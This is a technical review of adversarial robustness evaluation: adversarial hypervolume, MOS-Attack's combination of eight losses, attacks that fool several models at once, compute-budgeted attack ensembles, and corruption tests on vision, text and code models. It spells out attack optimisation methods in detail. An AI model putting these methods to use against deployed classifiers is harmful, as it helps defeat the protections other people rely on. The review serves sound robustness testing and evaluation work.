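Adversarial hypervolume scores a model over every perturbation budget up to a limit and takes into account how confident the model is in each answer. Guo and colleagues base the score on the Pareto front of perturbation size and margin. Robust accuracy, by comparison, covers a single budget and does not reflect confidence.

### The curve for one image

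The margin is the model's probability for the correct class y minus its highest probability for any other class i, with negative values set to zero:

margin(δ) = max( 0, p(y | x + δ) − max p(i | x + δ) )

If a model gives a picture of a cat 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "deer", the margin is 0.5. When the model gets the picture wrong, the margin is zero.

Let F(z) be the lowest margin that any change of size z or less can produce. This curve never rises, because a larger budget still allows every smaller change. The score is the area under the curve up to a limit ε, divided by ε:

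AH = (1/ε) ∫ F(z) dz, for z from 0 to ε

The score runs from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a more robust model. A model's overall score is the average over the test images.

### A series of ordinary attacks traces the front

Suzuki and colleagues proposed nearly the same two objectives for an evolutionary search. A tester who has gradients can instead use the ε-constraint method, which here means running a fixed-budget attack at a series of budgets. This method can reach every point on the front. If a point on the front has size s and margin m, no change of size s or less can have a margin below m, because it would dominate that point. A fixed-budget attack with budget s therefore reaches m, provided it finds the best solution.

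Guo and colleagues assume in this argument that PGD finds the lowest margin at every budget, which no one can guarantee for a neural network. They use ordinary attacks, so they add to testing a way of reporting the whole curve, not a new kind of search.

The front ends at the perturbation size where the margin first reaches zero. A minimal-perturbation attack searches for this size, so the curve contains the results of both standard attacks.

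### From ten attacks to an area

The calculation for one image has four steps.

1. Divide the limit ε into N equal steps. Guo and colleagues use ten.
2. Run a strong attack at each of the budgets ε/N, 2ε/N, and so on up to ε. Theirs is Auto-PGD with the margin as its loss, for 20 rounds at each budget.
3. Record the margin that each attack reaches.
4. Add up the margins and divide by N.

AH ≈ ( F(ε/N) + F(2ε/N) + … + F(ε) ) / N

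Each term is the height of the curve at the end of a step, where the curve is lowest within that step. If the attacks find the lowest margins, the sum is never larger than the true area.

Adversarial hypervolume is named after the hypervolume indicator, which the survey *The Hypervolume Indicator* (2020) describes as one of the most used scores for the results of a multi-objective search. The indicator measures the region that a set of solutions dominates, bounded by a reference point. According to *Expected Hypervolume Maximization for Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties* (2026), every point on the true front should dominate the reference point, which here would be the corner with the largest perturbation size and a margin of 1. Guo and colleagues instead use the opposite corner, (0, 0), and so measure the region on the other side of the front. For an exact curve on axes from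 0 to 1, the two areas add up to 1.

The choice of corner matters when an attack fails. Suppose an attack lowers the margin to 0.3 at half the budget, but lowers it only to 0.5 at the full budget. The smaller change is still allowed at the full budget, so the true margin there is at most 0.3. The failed attack doesn't affect the usual indicator, because the other solution dominates it. The formula of Guo and colleagues gives an area of 0.5 instead of 0.3, which makes the model look more robust. A tester can prevent this by carrying the best change found so far over to each larger budget.

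Guo and colleagues also bound the error from using only N budgets. If the margin falls by at most L₀ per unit of perturbation size, their bound is L₀ε²/N before division by ε. Evaluating their integral exactly halves this bound. A simpler bound doesn't need L₀. The error in each step is at most the drop in the margin times the step's width. The drops add up to F(0) − F(ε), which is at most 1, so the error in the final score is at most 1/N.

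With ten budgets, the true area could therefore be up to 0.1 above the reported score. In a test on one adversarially trained model, Guo and colleagues found that the error shrank in proportion to 1/N and was negligible beyond ten budgets. But they measured the error against the score from 20 budgets, which is also too low. If the error is proportional to 1/N, their comparison shows only half of the error at ten budgets.

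### Two models with the same score

The table gives the margins of two hypothetical models on one image, using four budgets.

| Model | 25% of ε | 50% of ε | 75% of ε | 100% of ε | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.25 |

Model A starts out more confident, but only B is still correct at the full budget. A robust accuracy test at ε would count A as a failure and B as a success. Hypervolume gives them the same score, because A's extra confidence under small changes makes up for its error under the largest one. Publishing the whole curve would show the difference.

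### Results on CIFAR-10

Guo and colleagues scored their own model and several published ones on CIFAR-10, with perturbation limits of 0.5 under ℓ2 and 8/255 under ℓ∞. The table shows seven of the models, and its second column lists the researchers who trained them.

| Network | Training | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 | Hypervolume, ℓ2 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ | Hypervolume, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10 | ordinary | 0.35% | 0.169 | 0.00% | 0.061 |
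| ResNet-18 | Guo | 76.28% | 0.725 | 54.70% | 0.462 |
| ResNet-18 | Rade | 76.34% | 0.589 | 57.71% | 0.364 |
| ResNet-18 | Sehwag | 74.90% | 0.638 | 57.13% | 0.429 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | Sehwag | 77.69% | 0.671 | 61.77% | 0.499 |
| WideResNet-28-10 | Wang | 83.84% | 0.614 | 72.35% | 0.429 |
| WideResNet-70-16 | Rebuffi | 80.56% | 0.617 | 66.04% | 0.440 |

Robust accuracy and hypervolume both separate the undefended model from the rest, but they rank the defended models in almost unrelated orders. Across the nine defended models tested under each norm, the rank correlation (calculated from the published scores) is 0.08 under ℓ2 and 0.03 under ℓ∞, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Wang's model has the highest robust accuracy under both norms, but ranks fifth on hypervolume under ℓ2 and seventh under ℓ∞. The researchers nevertheless conclude that the two measures generally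 agree.

Some hypervolume differences are also very small. Three versions of WideResNet-34-10 scored between 0.4978 and 0.4993 under ℓ∞, a range far smaller than the possible error from using ten budgets.

Guo and colleagues suggest using hypervolume to choose between models with similar robust accuracy. Their own ResNet-18 and Rade's are within 0.1 points of each other under ℓ2, but their hypervolumes are 0.725 and 0.589. The scores alone don't show whether this is because their model resists smaller changes better or only because it is more confident when it is right.

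### Training for hypervolume

Their model comes from a training method designed to raise the curve at every budget. The method builds on TRADES, a form of adversarial training that penalises the model both for errors on ordinary images and for predictions that change under attack. To this it adds a budget that rises in equal steps with each pass through the training data until it reaches ε, and synthetic training images from a generative model. Guo and colleagues removed these two additions one at a time.

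| Training | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 | Hypervolume, ℓ2 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ | Hypervolume, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 76.28% | 0.7250 | 54.70% | 0.4622 |
| Fixed budget | 74.12% | 0.6978 | 53.03% | 0.4556 |
| No synthetic images | 63.74% | 0.7292 | 40.84% | 0.5626 |

The rising budget slightly improved every measure. In a further test under ℓ∞, it gave a higher hypervolume than a fixed budget at limits of 8/255, 12/255 and 16/255, but a lower one at 4/255.

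Removing the synthetic images had a much larger effect. Under ℓ∞, robust accuracy fell by almost 14 points, while hypervolume rose by 0.1 and exceeded that of every published model in the comparison. A developer who trained only for hypervolume would have chosen this version, even though it fails on far more images at the full perturbation budget.

Guo and colleagues explain that the model may be over-confident without the synthetic images, and they conclude that testers need both hypervolume and robust accuracy. That advice is reasonable, but it means hypervolume can't replace robust accuracy for ranking models. The model's advantage must come from larger margins or from images it still gets right at smaller budgets. Publishing robust accuracy at all ten budgets would show how much comes from each.

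### Raising the score without changing an answer

Multiplying a classifier's raw scores by a positive constant can make PGD fail, and it also changes the margins without changing any answer. With two classes, a gap of g between the raw scores gives a margin of tanh(g/2). If models A and B have two classes, multiplying their raw scores by ten raises A's hypervolume from 0.25 to 0.69 and B's from 0.25 to 0.94. As the constant grows, every positive margin approaches 1, so the hypervolumes approach 0.75 for A and 1 for B, which are the shares of the four budgets at which each model is right.

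Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, remove this dependence on scale in their own analysis. They measure the margin in raw scores and divide it by

L = ε‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the margin at the original image. The norm here is ℓ2 for an ℓ2 budget and ℓ1 for an ℓ∞ budget. L is the largest drop in the margin that a straight-line approximation predicts within the budget. Multiplying the raw scores by a constant multiplies both the margin and L, so the ratio stays the same.

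A tester could divide the margins in a hypervolume calculation by L in the same way. But a model with an almost flat gradient at the original image would then get a very large ratio, even if an attack could easily fool it from a nearby point.

### Input transformations

Guo and colleagues also wanted a measure that could distinguish between weak defences, which all have robust accuracy near zero. They tested three defences that process a picture before it reaches the model. JPEG compression discards fine detail, feature squeezing reduces the number of colours, and spatial smoothing blurs the picture.

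| Defence | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 | Hypervolume, ℓ2 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ | Hypervolume, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.35% | 0.1688 | 0.00% | 0.0611 |
| JPEG compression | 7.61% | 0.0521 | 3.19% | 0.0001 |
| Feature squeezing | 3.28% | 0.0418 | 1.61% | 0.0394 |
| Spatial smoothing | 20.21% | 0.2033 | 5.91% | 0.0105 |

Robust accuracy rose in all six cases, but hypervolume fell in five. Guo and colleagues take this to mean that the transformations resist small changes but not large ones. The drop in hypervolume suggests the opposite, since a defence that resisted small changes would have kept the margins high at small budgets.

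Some of these figures also seem to contradict each other. Under ℓ∞, 3.19% of images survived the full budget with JPEG compression, so each should have had a positive margin at all ten budgets. Yet an average hypervolume of 0.0001 over all images means the survivors scored less than 0.005 on average. With feature squeezing, the mean of 0.0394 and standard deviation of 0.1945 are possible together only if nearly every image scored close to 0 or 1, with about 3.9% close to 1. But an image can score above 0.9 only if it survives the full budget, and just 1.61% did.

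The robust accuracies may also be too high. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *How Many Perturbations Break This Model?*, tested the same three defences on a ResNet-18 with attacks adapted to each. For JPEG compression, they used a version that lets gradients pass through. Robust accuracy was 0% for all three defences under both norms, at nearly the same budgets. Guo and colleagues used a different network, so the comparison isn't exact, but the 7.61% for JPEG compression may well reflect a weak attack.

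### Weak attacks raise the whole curve

If an attack fails at many budgets, the curve is too high throughout, and testing more budgets doesn't correct it. The ImageNet results of Guo and colleagues appear to have this problem. Scionis and colleagues ran AutoAttack on what seem to be two of the same models, also at 4/255 under ℓ∞.

| Model | Guo: accuracy before attack | Guo: robust accuracy | Scionis: robust accuracy |
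|---|---|---|---|
| Wong | 52.71% | 49.55% | 27.7% |
| Engstrom | 61.93% | 58.84% | 32.2% |

Scionis and colleagues used only 1,000 images, but that can't explain gaps of more than 20 points. In the tests by Guo and colleagues, even an undefended ResNet-50 had 26.98% robust accuracy and a hypervolume of 0.3093, almost equal to the 0.3100 of Wong's model. Guo and colleagues' CIFAR-10 figures look sounder, because they report 57.71% for Rade's ResNet-18 under ℓ∞ and Scionis and colleagues report 57.6%.

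The number of steps in each attack can also matter a lot. Huang and colleagues attacked 42 image models using PGD with 10 steps and then with 200. The robust accuracy of one model, ViT-B/16, fell from 60.1% to 8.4% (counting only images it had classified correctly before the attack), while another model lost 2 points. Accuracy after 10 steps did not predict which models would lose the most (the rank correlation was −0.006). Most of the models that Guo and colleagues tested had been through adversarial training, so 20 steps may have been closer to enough for them than these results suggest.

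Longer attacks take much more computing time, especially at ten budgets. When Huang and colleagues went from 10 steps to 200, the time on a graphics processor rose from about 2 hours to 41. They found a quick way to decide which models need the longer attack. For each image, they measured how much further 10 steps lowered the margin than a single step did, and divided the difference by L. Each model's median had a rank correlation of 0.81 with its loss of accuracy in the longer attack, compared with 0.58 without the division by L. The 11 models with the highest medians were all among the 17 that lost at least 20 points in the longer attack. Picking 11 models by their accuracy after 10 steps would have found only 5 of the 17.

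### Area under the robust accuracy curve

Few papers seem to have used adversarial hypervolume. Papers from 2026 that score models over a range of perturbation budgets use the area under the robust accuracy curve, which does not account for the model's confidence. One of them, *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP* (2026), calls this area "not a new metric" and uses it for classifiers that learn from streaming data. Scionis and colleagues use the area to compare attacks and defences.

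This area divided by the number of images is the average minimal distance. An image's minimal distance d is the smallest change that makes the model fail on it, with d = 0 if the model is already wrong and d = ε if no change up to ε makes it fail. The image counts as correct at every budget below d and as wrong from d onward, so it contributes d to the area. For three images with distances of 0, 0.5ε and ε, the average is 0.5ε.

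For each image, adversarial hypervolume weights every perturbation budget at which the attack fails by the model's margin at that budget. Margins are at most 1, so the hypervolume can't exceed the area under the robust accuracy curve when both are scaled from 0 to 1. The area under the curve isn't weighted by margin, so it doesn't change when a developer multiplies the model's raw scores by a positive constant, as long as the attack works equally well.

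Scionis and colleagues warn that any score based on area doesn't show whether a model is robust to small or large changes, and they advise looking at the part of the curve that matters for the application. For example, a tester worried about barely visible changes should compare models at small perturbation budgets.

Their results also suggest that testing under several norms can matter more than extending the range of budgets. They observed only one pair of models swap ranks under ℓ∞ beyond the usual budget, but the model that ranked first on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ ranked in the bottom half under each of the other three norms.

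### How common the errors are

The measures so far depend on the worst change at each size, however rare it is. In *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) count an image as robust if the model is right for at least a share 1 − ρ of random changes within the budget. With ρ = 0.01, the model may be wrong on up to 1% of them. This suits a tester concerned about accidental noise, but an attacker can search for the changes that the model gets wrong.

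Models trained against attacks usually do well on this measure too. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 models. Adversarial training usually improved robustness to both attacks and random changes. The methods designed for random changes kept higher accuracy on ordinary images but protected less against attacks.

Olivier and Raj estimate how common successful attacks are. They point out that a defence could remove 99% of the harmful changes around every image and still have a robust accuracy of 0%. They call their measure adversarial sparsity. Under ℓ∞, they start with a random change that moves every colour value up or down by the full ε. They then use an attack to set the direction for a growing random subset of the values, until the model makes an error. Sparsity is the average number of values the attack has to set, so a higher number means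 that harmful changes are rarer.

The undefended ResNet-18 had a sparsity of about 57, and adversarially trained models had sparsities above 200. With JPEG compression, sparsity was about 81, so the defence seems to remove some harmful changes, even though attacks still succeed on every image. Hypervolume gave nearly the opposite result for JPEG compression under ℓ∞, with a score close to zero.

Guo and colleagues object that sparsity applies to a single budget and would take too long to compute over a range of budgets. It also considers only changes exactly as large as the budget allows. For a model adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, Olivier and Raj found that sparsity was higher at 0.5 than at slightly smaller sizes. They suggest that for some images, training had removed the harmful changes of size 0.5 but left smaller ones, which an attack can still find if it may use any size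 up to 0.5.

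## Combining loss functions, target models and compute cost in one attack

In some multi-objective attacks, every objective is meant to raise the attack success rate. The objectives may be several loss functions, or the losses of several models that one perturbation should fool. A tester who runs such an attack usually wants one strong result, not a set of trade-offs, so the extra objectives are worth having only if the attack succeeds more often than a simpler one that uses the same amount of computation.

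### Stand-ins for misclassification

Losses such as cross-entropy are smooth substitutes for the 0–1 loss, which is 1 when the model is wrong and 0 when it is right. Different substitutes can rank the same two perturbations differently.

Suppose a model chooses between cat, dog and deer, and the picture shows a cat. Perturbation A leaves the three probabilities at 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, so the model still chooses cat, while B leaves them at 0.45, 0.50 and 0.05, so the model wrongly chooses dog.

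| Loss | What it measures | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | negative logarithm of the correct class's probability | 1.08 | 0.80 |
| Margin | highest raw score among wrong classes, minus the correct class's | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| DLR | the margin, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest raw scores | −1.00 | 0.05 |
| Boosted cross-entropy | cross-entropy, plus a term that grows with the highest wrong probability | 1.48 | 1.49 |

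Cross-entropy is higher for A because it ignores how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. The other three losses are higher for B, though boosted cross-entropy is only slightly higher. DLR has a different weakness in that it equals −1 whenever the model is right and the next two classes tie, whether the model is barely right or almost certain. Croce and Hein found that DLR worked best on average in Auto-PGD but could do poorly on classifiers whose output changes in jumps.

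People designed all four of these formulas by hand. *Tightening the Approximation Error of Adversarial Risk with Auto Loss Function Search* (2021) instead searched possible formulas automatically and extracted five short enough to read.

### MOS-Attack: a few perturbations for eight losses

AutoAttack compensates for unreliable losses by running several attacks, each with its own computation, and pooling the results. In *MOS-Attack*, Guo, Gong and colleagues (2025) combined eight losses in one attack: the four in the table and four found by automated search. Several of these researchers also worked on adversarial hypervolume.

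The usual Tchebycheff method would need a separate perturbation for each choice of weights, and probably more than eight of them. MOS-Attack keeps a small set of K perturbations instead. For each loss fᵢ it takes the highest value that any member of the set reaches, and then it tries to raise the lowest of these values:

maximise minᵢ maxₖ fᵢ(δₖ) over δ₁, …, δ_K

For example, suppose δ₁ scores 3 on one loss and 1 on another, while δ₂ scores 1 and 2. The best values on the two losses are 3 and 2, so the pair scores 2, the lower of these. Either perturbation alone would score 1.

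The minimum and maximum make the gradient jump whenever a different loss or perturbation takes the lead. Guo and colleagues therefore replace both with smooth approximations:

g = −μ log Σᵢ ( Σₖ exp(fᵢ(δₖ)/μ) )⁻¹

With a smaller μ, g follows the original more closely. In the example, g is 1.95 with μ = 1 and 2.00 with μ = 0.1. With μ = 1, about 51% of the gradient's weight goes to raising δ₂'s score of 2, the score that limits the pair. Another 27% goes to δ₁'s score of 3, and the other two scores share the rest.

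The attack applies the Auto-PGD update to the whole set of perturbations. At each step, it runs the model on all K altered images, computes the eight losses for each, moves all the perturbations along the gradient of g, and projects each one back into the budget separately. When progress stalls, it returns to the best set so far.

Most of the computation goes into passing images and gradients through the model, so extra losses add little. Five perturbations should take about as much computation as five ordinary attacks, compared with eight if each loss had its own perturbation. The paper supports this with a count of operations but gives no running times.

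Two of the searched losses in the formula have very different scales. One adds up exp(10pᵢ/max p) over the classes, where pᵢ is the probability of class i, so it is always at least e¹⁰, or about 22,000. The other never exceeds 1. Unless the losses are rescaled first, a rule that raises the lowest of the eight values would in effect leave out the loss that starts at 22,000. The paper describes rescaling them for a later analysis, but not for the attack.

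### Results on 17 models

Guo and colleagues tested 12 published CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255 and five ImageNet models at 4/255, all under ℓ∞. The table gives attack success rates for five of these 17 models. The "margin" column shows results for ACG, a competing 2022 attack that used a margin loss and took 100 steps, while the others took 50.

| Model | Cross-entropy, 5 starts | Margin, 5 starts | Eight attacks pooled | MOS-Attack, K = 1 | MOS-Attack, K = 5 |
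|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rade, ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | 39.28% | 42.45% | 42.78% | 42.59% | 42.77% |
| Chen, ResNet-50 (CIFAR-10) | 45.95% | 48.00% | 48.04% | 48.09% | 48.14% |
| Gowal, WideResNet-70-16 (CIFAR-10) | 31.62% | 32.54% | 33.50% | 33.33% | 33.51% |
| Salman, ResNet-18 (ImageNet) | 70.74% | 72.94% | 74.38% | 74.24% | 74.52% |
| Engstrom, ResNet-50 (ImageNet) | 67.82% | 67.72% | 70.12% | 69.86% | 69.92% |

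With five perturbations, MOS-Attack beat cross-entropy on every model, by 1.9 to 3.8 points. It performed about as well as the eight separate attacks while using less compute. It was ahead on ten models and behind on seven, never by more than 0.20 points, and the differences average almost exactly zero.

The gain over cross-entropy also seems to come more from the choice of losses than from combining them. Guo and colleagues ran two smaller versions on four models, one combining cross-entropy, margin and DLR, and the other combining three of the searched losses.

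| Model | Cross-entropy alone, 1 start | Three standard losses, K = 1 | Three searched losses, K = 1 | All eight losses, K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowal (2021), CIFAR-10 | 31.43% | 31.19% | 33.51% | 33.51% |
| Gowal (2020), CIFAR-10 | 31.89% | 31.63% | 33.91% | 33.92% |
| Rebuffi, CIFAR-10 | 30.45% | 30.23% | 33.03% | 33.10% |
| Salman, ImageNet | 59.02% | 58.82% | 60.86% | 61.14% |

Combining the three standard losses was slightly worse than using cross-entropy alone on all four models. Switching to searched losses added more than two points, and almost matched the full attack with a single perturbation. The paper reports that the best individual loss was a searched one on all 17 models, but it doesn't report how often that loss succeeded by itself. An attack with one well-chosen loss might do nearly as well.

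The perturbations also indicate that the losses conflict little. Guo and colleagues ran the attack with K = 8, picked out the perturbations needed to keep each loss near its best value, and counted a perturbation as effective on a loss if it reached at least 75% of that best value after rescaling. On CIFAR-10, 61.3% of these perturbations were effective on all eight losses, and on ImageNet 57.8% were. The 75% threshold is lenient, but if one perturbation is close to the best on every loss, the Pareto front shrinks almost to a point and there is little to trade off.

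The most common exceptions applied to the four hand-designed losses and two of the searched ones, and the next most common applied only to the other two searched losses. Those last two may differ because their formulas don't include the correct class. They are highest when the model gives all classes similar probabilities, so they don't reward a confident wrong answer. They can still produce errors because the model's initial prediction is usually correct, so lowering its top probability lowers that of the correct class.

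The ImageNet results cast more doubt on the hypervolume paper's figures. The success rates here appear to include images that the model misclassified without any attack, so subtracting each rate from 100% gives robust accuracy. For what seem to be the same models by Wong and Engstrom, robust accuracy is 26.9% and 30.1%, both more than 20 percentage points below the hypervolume paper's figures.

### Making the wrong answers differ

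Perturbations optimized for the same losses may not reveal different kinds of failure. In *Confound from All Sides, Distill with Resilience*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2025) used objectives that force the perturbations to vary. They wanted training examples for distillation, in which a small model learns to copy a large one, in this case a model that matches images with text.

The attack numbers the classes from 1 to C. One objective is the average class number, weighted by the small model's probabilities, and the other is C minus that average. The two always add up to C, so lowering one raises the other. Another loss term pushes both models towards errors. The attack solves the problem with several sets of weights, and the resulting examples lean towards different wrong classes. However, the numbering is arbitrary, and an average of 5 could mean either certainty about class 5 or an even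 split between classes 1 and 9.

The table gives the small model's robust accuracy after training on each kind of example.

| Training examples | ImageNet | Three other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | 29.1% | 16.9% |
| Targeted | 25.9% | 20.6% |
| Multi-objective | 36.6% | 24.7% |

Part of this gain may come from the number of examples. Average robust accuracy across 15 datasets was 35.7% with ten multi-objective examples per image, 32.2% with one, and 33.0% with untargeted examples.

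### One perturbation against several models

Objectives can conflict more seriously when each belongs to a different target. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (Bui, Le and colleagues, 2023) studies three such cases: a single perturbation must fool several models, work on a batch of images, or still work after several transformations of the image. In each case, fᵢ(δ) is the loss on target i, and all the losses share a budget.

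A standard method for this kind of problem is multiple-gradient descent. At every step it chooses weights wᵢ that are at least zero and add up to 1, so as to

minimise ‖ Σᵢ wᵢ ∇fᵢ(δ) ‖²

If any direction raises every loss, a small enough step along the resulting combination does too. But the rule gives more weight to targets with smaller gradients. For example, if two gradients are at right angles and have lengths 7 and 1, their weights are 0.02 and 0.98.

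Bui and colleagues attacked four adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models at once. EfficientNet's gradient had an average length of 0.98, compared with 4.29 to 7.35 for the other three, and EfficientNet received 53% of the weight. The weighting rule doesn't check whether the perturbation already fools a model, so the attack kept optimizing against EfficientNet after fooling it, while other models still gave the right answer.

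Their correction adds a penalty λΩ(w) to the quantity being minimised. If the perturbation already meets s of the m goals, the penalty can be written as

Ω(w) = Σ wᵢ² + (Σ wᵢ)² / (m − s)

where both sums cover only the goals already met. Suppose that in the example the model with the short gradient is already fooled. With λ = 100, its weight falls from 0.98 to 0.20, and the other model's rises to 0.80. The remaining 0.20 helps to keep the fooled model fooled. In effect, the attack uses the 0–1 loss to decide which targets need work, and a smooth loss to decide how to move.

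The table shows success rates with cross-entropy as the loss. "MinMax" is an earlier method that concentrates on the target with the lowest loss.

| Method | All four models | Average per model | GoogLeNet | EfficientNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 28.21% | 48.34% | 48.38% | 47.03% |
| MinMax | 35.75% | 51.56% | – | – |
| Multiple-gradient descent | 25.16% | 44.76% | 37.05% | 56.11% |
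| With the correction | 38.01% | 51.10% | 49.29% | 53.40% |

Plain multiple-gradient descent did worse than equal weights. Against four ResNet-18 models, whose gradients were more alike, it did better than equal weights, with 32.50% against 28.17%. The correction raised its result to 41.01%. Bui and colleagues also tried three multi-task learning methods, including one that maximises hypervolume, on the four different models. None exceeded 30.23%, and none uses information about which models are already fooled.

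The corrected method's advantage over MinMax is smaller, between 0.6 and 3.1 points across three loss functions and two datasets. Bui and colleagues argue that MinMax can pick the wrong target, because when they compared models of different designs under cross-entropy, they saw no clear relation between a model's loss and how often the attack fooled it.

For universal perturbations, the better method depended on batch size. When four CIFAR-10 images shared a perturbation, MinMax fooled the model on 50.1% of images and the corrected method on 48.0%. With 20 images, MinMax fooled it on 14.7%, the corrected method on 30.1% and equal weights on 24.3%. This is probably because a large batch nearly always contains an image that no shared perturbation can make the model misclassify, and MinMax concentrates on that image.

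The transformation test used seven versions of each image, including flips, crops and changes in brightness. Plain multiple-gradient descent succeeded on 87.5% of vertically flipped images but only 33.9% of horizontally flipped ones. It fooled the model on all seven versions 21.3% of the time, compared with 31.1% for the corrected method and 30.5% for MinMax.

Conflicting gradients are still a problem for attacks built on several models. *Harmonizing Intra-coherence and Inter-divergence in Ensemble Attacks for Adversarial Transferability* (2025) looks for directions that the models' gradients share, in the hope that the perturbation will also fool models the attacker can't inspect. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026) found that attacks built on two closely related object detectors worked far less well against unseen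 models than attacks built on two different kinds. Success rose as the number of models grew from two to four, but *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) notes that the time and memory needed to compute gradients through many models at once limit the practical use of these attacks.

### Compute time in the attacker's budget

Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022), in *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, made computation part of the attacker's budget. They first split well-known attacks into components and recombined the components. Each resulting attack has one of four loss settings, one of three rules for choosing which features to change, one of three norms and one of four optimisers. It can also start from a random point, rewrite the input in a form that can't leave the valid range, or do both. This gives 4 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 2 × 2 = 576 attacks, of which only eight were already known.

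The budget that an attack uses is

B = ‖δ‖ₚ + θT

where T is the computing time and θ is the weight on time. Suppose one attack has a perturbation of size 0.2 and takes 0.3 units of time, while another has size 0.4 and takes 0.05. If time is free, the slow attack is cheaper, at 0.2 against 0.4. With θ = 2 it costs 0.8, and the fast one costs 0.5. Because this is a weighted sum, an attack that is middling on both counts may not come first at any θ.

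To evaluate the 576 attacks, Sheatsley and colleagues defined the Pareto Ensemble Attack, which at each budget takes the result of whichever attack lowers the model's accuracy most. Its accuracy curve therefore lies at or below that of every individual attack, and the area between its curve and an attack's curve measures how far that attack falls short. It is more a benchmark than a usable attack, because building it requires running all the others.

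The Pareto Ensemble Attack gives an upper bound on what any *single* attack in the collection achieves, but using several attacks together can do better. Suppose two attacks with equal budgets each fool a model on a different half of the images. The Pareto Ensemble Attack picks one of them and leaves accuracy at 50%, whereas choosing the better attack for each image would reduce it to zero.

No attack was best across all budgets. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the best new combination under ℓ2 needed half the budget of Carlini and Wagner's attack to push accuracy below 1%. Under ℓ∞, the saving over the best known attack was only 8%. Rankings also changed with the setting:

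- The ten best attacks on an ordinary MNIST model, under ℓ2 with time free, had a median rank of 445 out of 576 on a model with adversarial training.
- Rankings on CIFAR-10 had little in common with those on the other six datasets.
- Charging for time changed the MNIST rankings considerably under ℓ0 but hardly at all under ℓ∞.

The best loss to use as a stand-in for misclassification also changed. On ordinary CIFAR-10 models, cross-entropy beat DLR in about half of the paired comparisons, but on adversarially trained models it won 96% of them. Sheatsley and colleagues suggest this is because the models had trained against an attack that used cross-entropy. An attacker who commits to one loss therefore risks using the weaker one for a given model, even if the losses rarely conflict on a given image.

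Later benchmarks count passes through the model instead of seconds. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) compared 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image. It scored them against an ideal made up of the smallest successful perturbation that any of them found for each image, which avoids the weakness in the example of the two halves. No attack matched this ideal. On CIFAR-10, the top score was 97.6% of the ideal under ℓ∞ and 93.2% under ℓ1. Settings mattered a great deal. Under ℓ1, the original Auto-PGD scored 90.9%, but one software library's version scored about 26% because it made five random starts instead of one and ran out of passes before it could try smaller perturbations.

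Scionis and colleagues used this kind of measure to divide a fixed number of queries among attacks. Their procedure starts with no queries assigned and repeatedly gives more to whichever attack offers the largest improvement per extra query. On models not used in the selection, 4,000 queries reached 99.29% of the pool's full strength under ℓ∞, and 12,000 reached 99.57%. Under ℓ1, the same increase raised the score from 97.83% to 98.94%. At the usual ℓ∞ budget, however, the 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on only 5 of 13 models.

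A tester can also save queries when comparing two defences. More queries can only lower a model's curve, so if a new defence is below an established one after 4,000 queries, and the established one has had the full 12,000, the tester can reject the new one and stop testing it. The comparison holds only for the attacks in the pool. These all follow gradients, so a defence that merely hides its gradients could still rank higher.

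## Combined corruptions: a test against a fully known Pareto front

A tester usually can't tell how much of the true Pareto front a search has missed, because nobody can try every possible change to a photograph or a loan application. *TESTNAV* (Arif, Hartung and colleagues, August 2026) uses a problem small enough to check. Its search combines four ordinary corruptions, such as blur or typing errors, each at one of six levels. The researchers evaluated all 1,296 combinations, so they could count how many members of the true front each search had found.

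TESTNAV applies one combination of corruptions to a whole test set and measures the average effect, instead of tailoring a change to each input. This suits a tester worried about poor cameras or careless typing more than one worried about an attacker.

### Four corruptions at six levels

A combination is a list of four levels, c = (c₁, c₂, c₃, c₄), each from 0 (no change) to 5 (strongest). On photographs, (0, 5, 0, 0) applies only glass blur, at full strength, and (1, 5, 1, 1) adds a little speckle noise, brightening and pixelation.

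| Benchmark | Test inputs | Model | Corruptions | Score on unaltered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny-ImageNet (photographs) | 10,000 | CaiT-S36 | speckle noise, glass blur, brightness, pixelation | 86.7% |
| QQP (pairs of questions) | 1,000 | RoBERTa-base | synonyms, typing errors, contractions, punctuation | 91.2% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 164 | CodeGen-2B-mono | typing errors, random capitals, stray spaces, extra lines | 23.2% |
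| MBPP (programming) | 974 | CodeGen-2B-mono | the same as HumanEval | 31.9% |

On QQP, the model decides whether two questions mean the same thing, and on the programming benchmarks it writes a short Python function from a description. Those corruptions come from *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022), which applied them one at a time. In one example, typing errors turn "at least" into "ar leasy". The model gets credit for a problem only if it writes correct code for all five randomly corrupted copies of the prompt.

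### Loss of performance and fidelity

TESTNAV maximises two objectives. One is the loss of performance:

loss(c) = max( 0, score on unaltered inputs − score under c )

The other objective is fidelity, or how closely the corrupted inputs resemble the originals. Arif and colleagues measured it in two ways on each benchmark and rescaled both objectives to run from 0 to 1.

- SSIM compares the local brightness, contrast and structure of each corrupted photograph with those of its original.
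- KID compares the whole set of corrupted photographs with the whole set of originals, using features that a neural network extracts.
- chrF counts the short runs of characters that the corrupted and original texts share.
- BERT-F1 compares the texts through a language model's internal representations of their words.

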